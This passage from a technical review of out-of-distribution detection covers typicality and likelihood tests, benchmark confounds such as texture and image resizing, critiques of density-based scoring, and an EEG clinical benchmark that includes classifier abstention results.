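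Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, found a failure of this kind with real photographs. The one-statistic version of their method, DiffPath, measures how sharply an image's path to noise bends. They tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs and their negatives, made by reversing the sign of every pixel value on a scale from −1 to 1. The paths of a photograph and its negative are roughly mirror images and bend equally sharply, so the AUROC was 0.500. A version with six statistics, some of which preserve signs, reached 0.994. But with a model trained on ImageNet, using six statistics instead of one lowered the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.965 to 0.856.

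The theorem rules out a test that works against every out-distribution, so anyone who claims that a test works has to say which out-distributions it is for. It does not show that any single distribution defeats all tests. Some blind spots may not matter, because Q may differ only slightly from P or consist of ordinary inputs in unusual proportions, such as a stream of MNIST images that are all the digit 1.

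### When a two-sided test is blind too

The single-input typicality test uses only the distance between log p(x) and the average log-likelihood of the training data. If the log-likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same distribution, the test does no better than chance at telling them apart.

Zhang and colleagues go further and state that the typicality test is no better than chance whenever the same is true of the one-sided likelihood test. They reason that subtracting a constant entropy only shifts and scales the distribution of log-likelihoods. They overlook that the test then takes the absolute value, which gives the same score to negative log-likelihoods equally far above and below the entropy.

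Suppose the log-likelihoods of ordinary inputs are normally distributed around the training average with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows AUROC values for three invented sets of unfamiliar inputs.

| Log-likelihoods of unfamiliar inputs | Flag low likelihood | Two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| Same average, standard deviation 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Same average, standard deviation ⅓ | 0.50 | 0.20 |
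| Same distances from the average, but always above it | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A one-sided AUROC of 0.5 therefore does not determine whether a two-sided test will do well, do badly or fail completely. The second row resembles what Bomatter and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where the one-sided test was at chance and the two-sided test did worse. In the third row, the likelihoods clearly differ but the two-sided test cannot detect the difference, while flagging only high likelihoods would give an AUROC of 0.75.

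### What the usual benchmarks reward

Most of the evidence for typicality tests comes from pairs of image datasets that differ in texture, sharpness and collection method as well as content. Wang and colleagues showed that a detector can separate most standard pairs using texture alone. The linear version of their white-noise test uses a multivariate Gaussian instead of a deep model, so it cannot represent a face or a house number. Its AUROC was still at least 0.90 on every standard pair except CIFAR-10 against CelebA.

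A high score on such a pair is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what its training images depict. Wang and colleagues suggest using the linear test as a first check because it takes little compute, and they want benchmarks to include cases that cannot be solved from texture.

Results on the easy pairs also depend heavily on the model. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the two-sided likelihood test had AUROCs of 1.00 against MNIST, FashionMNIST and Omniglot under PixelCNN++, but 0.42, 0.36 and 0.46 under a VAE.

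Resizing can create a difference that was not in the original images. Heng and colleagues' ImageNet model takes images of 64 × 64 pixels, so they enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs and shrank CelebA faces. Only the enlarged images became blurred. To treat both alike, they first shrank the larger images to 32 × 32 pixels and then enlarged everything to 64 × 64. The table gives AUROC values for the six-statistic DiffPath before and after this correction. Textures is a collection of photographs of surfaces and patterns.

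| In-distribution data | Out-of-distribution data | Unequal resizing | Equal resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.856 | 0.856 |

The result for the last pair did not change, because both datasets start at 32 × 32 pixels. In the first pair, the apparent ability to tell faces from animals and vehicles came entirely from the resizing.

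### Benchmarks that change only the content

Wang and colleagues built two kinds of benchmark in which texture and background differ less between the datasets. The first tests models trained on CIFAR-10 on CIFAR-100 images, leaving out vehicles and non-insect animals because they overlap with the CIFAR-10 classes. Both datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so they share many low-level features.

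The second kind uses images from BigGAN, a generator that takes a class label as input. Setting the label halfway between two classes, such as elephant and magpie, produces a blend of the two. The researchers used these blends as the training data and ordinary images of the two classes as the unfamiliar data. They chose the classes by hand so that the backgrounds would match.

| Unfamiliar data | Model | One-sided likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | Compression ratio | White noise |
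|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of CIFAR-100 | PixelCNN++ | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Part of CIFAR-100 | VAE | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Sea snake, electric ray | PixelCNN++ | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Sea snake, electric ray | VAE | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Bus, vending machine | PixelCNN++ | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Bus, vending machine | VAE | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
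| Elephant, magpie | PixelCNN++ | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Elephant, magpie | VAE | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

On the generated images, the two-sided test never beat Bishop's rule. The test's large advantage on SVHN depends on the unfamiliar images being smoother than the training data. Under PixelCNN++, the compression ratio did worse than chance on buses and vending machines because the method assumes that unfamiliar images are simpler than familiar ones, and here they were slightly more complex.

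These are only three generated datasets, and blends of two animals are unusual training data. Still, the ranking of the tests changed with the benchmark, as one would expect from the impossibility result.

### Whether density answers the right question

Li and colleagues argue that these methods measure the wrong thing. Most of their paper concerns classifiers, whose confidence measures certainty about a label, not whether the input is familiar. They extend the criticism to generative models. The goal is to find the probability that an input x came from another distribution. By Bayes' rule, this depends on the ratio q(x)/p(x), where q is the density of the other distribution and p is the density of the training distribution, but a model of the training data supplies only p(x).

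One of their examples concerns inputs that are individually rare but valid. The training data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, and the user wants to detect other animals. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed has a probability of 1/2,000 and each cat breed 1/20. Under Bishop's rule, every dog is far more suspicious than every cat, although both are in the training data.

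A typicality test would treat dogs and cats the same in this case. The surprise is 7.6 nats for a dog and 3.0 for a cat, and the entropy is 5.3 nats, which is 2.3 from each. But an unfamiliar input with a surprise near 5.3 nats would seem more typical than any dog or cat. If 90% of the animals were dogs, the cats would be 2.2 nats from the entropy and the dogs only 0.2, so the test would rate every cat as more suspicious than every dog. Li and colleagues would rather model only the categories that matter to the user, here "dog" and "cat", though they admit that such a representation can be hard to specify.

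Their other objection is that typicality depends on which feature of the data one checks. For a high-dimensional Gaussian, both the length of a sample and the average of its coordinates are almost constant. The origin has an extremely atypical length but an ordinary average. Li and colleagues add that a point of typical length looks highly atypical by its average, but this is true of only a few such points, such as (1, 1, …, 1), whose average is 55 standard deviations too high in 3,072 dimensions. The definition of the typical set does single out length in this example, but only through the density, which Le Lan and Dinh showed depends on the coordinate system.

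The criticism is right about what a density can prove, but no method can meet the standard it sets. Nobody can compute the ratio without assumptions about q, and the impossibility result applies to every alternative as well. A typicality test relies on the assumption that the changes a user worries about will shift the likelihood. Users can check this by altering their own data in ways they expect to see in practice. Rare inputs may also deserve a warning even when they are valid because, as Bishop originally argued, the network has trained on few examples like them. Users can test both points by measuring whether the system makes mistakes on the flagged inputs.

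### A clinical test on brain recordings

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, published in August 2026, makes that measurement. Bomatter and Gouk used two hospital datasets. TUAB has recordings labelled normal or abnormal from more than 2,300 people. CAUEEG has 1,122 people, labelled healthy, mildly impaired or having dementia. They trained a classifier and a flow-matching model for each dataset.

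They altered the test recordings in five ways, at three levels each. The table gives AUROC values for TUAB. Classifier confidence is the highest probability the classifier gives to any label, and low values count as suspicious.

| Change to the recording | Classifier confidence | Bishop's rule | Typicality | Density of states | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 125 Hz, not 100 Hz | 0.517 | 0.369 | 0.559 | 0.556 | 0.947 |
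| Sampled at 200 Hz, not 100 Hz | 0.383 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| Two channels swapped | 0.549 | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.526 | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Different reference electrode | 0.517 | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Activity below 2 Hz removed | 0.514 | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.604 |
| Activity below 8 Hz removed | 0.446 | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
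| Activity above 15 Hz removed | 0.511 | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

Classifier confidence performed close to chance on most changes, which supports Li and colleagues' main argument. Typicality and density of states estimation detected large changes in smoothness but almost entirely missed swapped channels and missing slow activity. On CAUEEG, density of states estimation did much better than typicality. It scored 0.982 against 0.819 when all channels were shuffled, and beat Signal in the Noise in six of the 15 conditions.

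The researchers then let the TUAB classifier abstain. They used Signal in the Noise, set to flag about 1% of ordinary segments, and separately rejected segments on which the classifier had less than a 60% chance of being right. The mixed data were half ordinary segments and half segments sampled at 200 Hz.

| Reason to abstain | Ordinary data: answered | Ordinary data: correct | Mixed data: answered | Mixed data: correct |
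|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Signal in the Noise | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Low classifier confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Either | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Without abstention, the classifier must have been right on only about 54.5% of the altered segments, barely better than guessing between two labels. Signal in the Noise removed nearly all of those segments. Filtering by classifier confidence removed few of them but was better at finding difficult ordinary cases. Sensitivity to low-level differences was therefore useful here, because those differences caused the classifier to fail, whereas on image benchmarks it makes detectors look better than they are.

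Signal in the Noise reports that test scores for unaltered segments had little relation to accuracy, except in the most extreme 1%, where accuracy dropped. Bomatter and Gouk think these segments come from rare types of recordings that the model hardly saw in training. That gives some support to flagging rare but valid inputs.

An unfamiliar input does not always lead to a mistake, however. In a smaller experiment, Signal in the Noise trained a classifier on data from one of nine people imagining hand movements. Its test separated all eight others from that person, even though the classifier did better on two of them than on the person it had learned from.

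The benchmark's main results concern artificial changes to the signal, and differences between groups of patients may be harder to detect. Only 14 of the 950 people in the CAUEEG training data were under 50. When Bomatter and Gouk applied the CAUEEG models to TUAB, which includes many younger people, no method's scores showed a clear trend with age.
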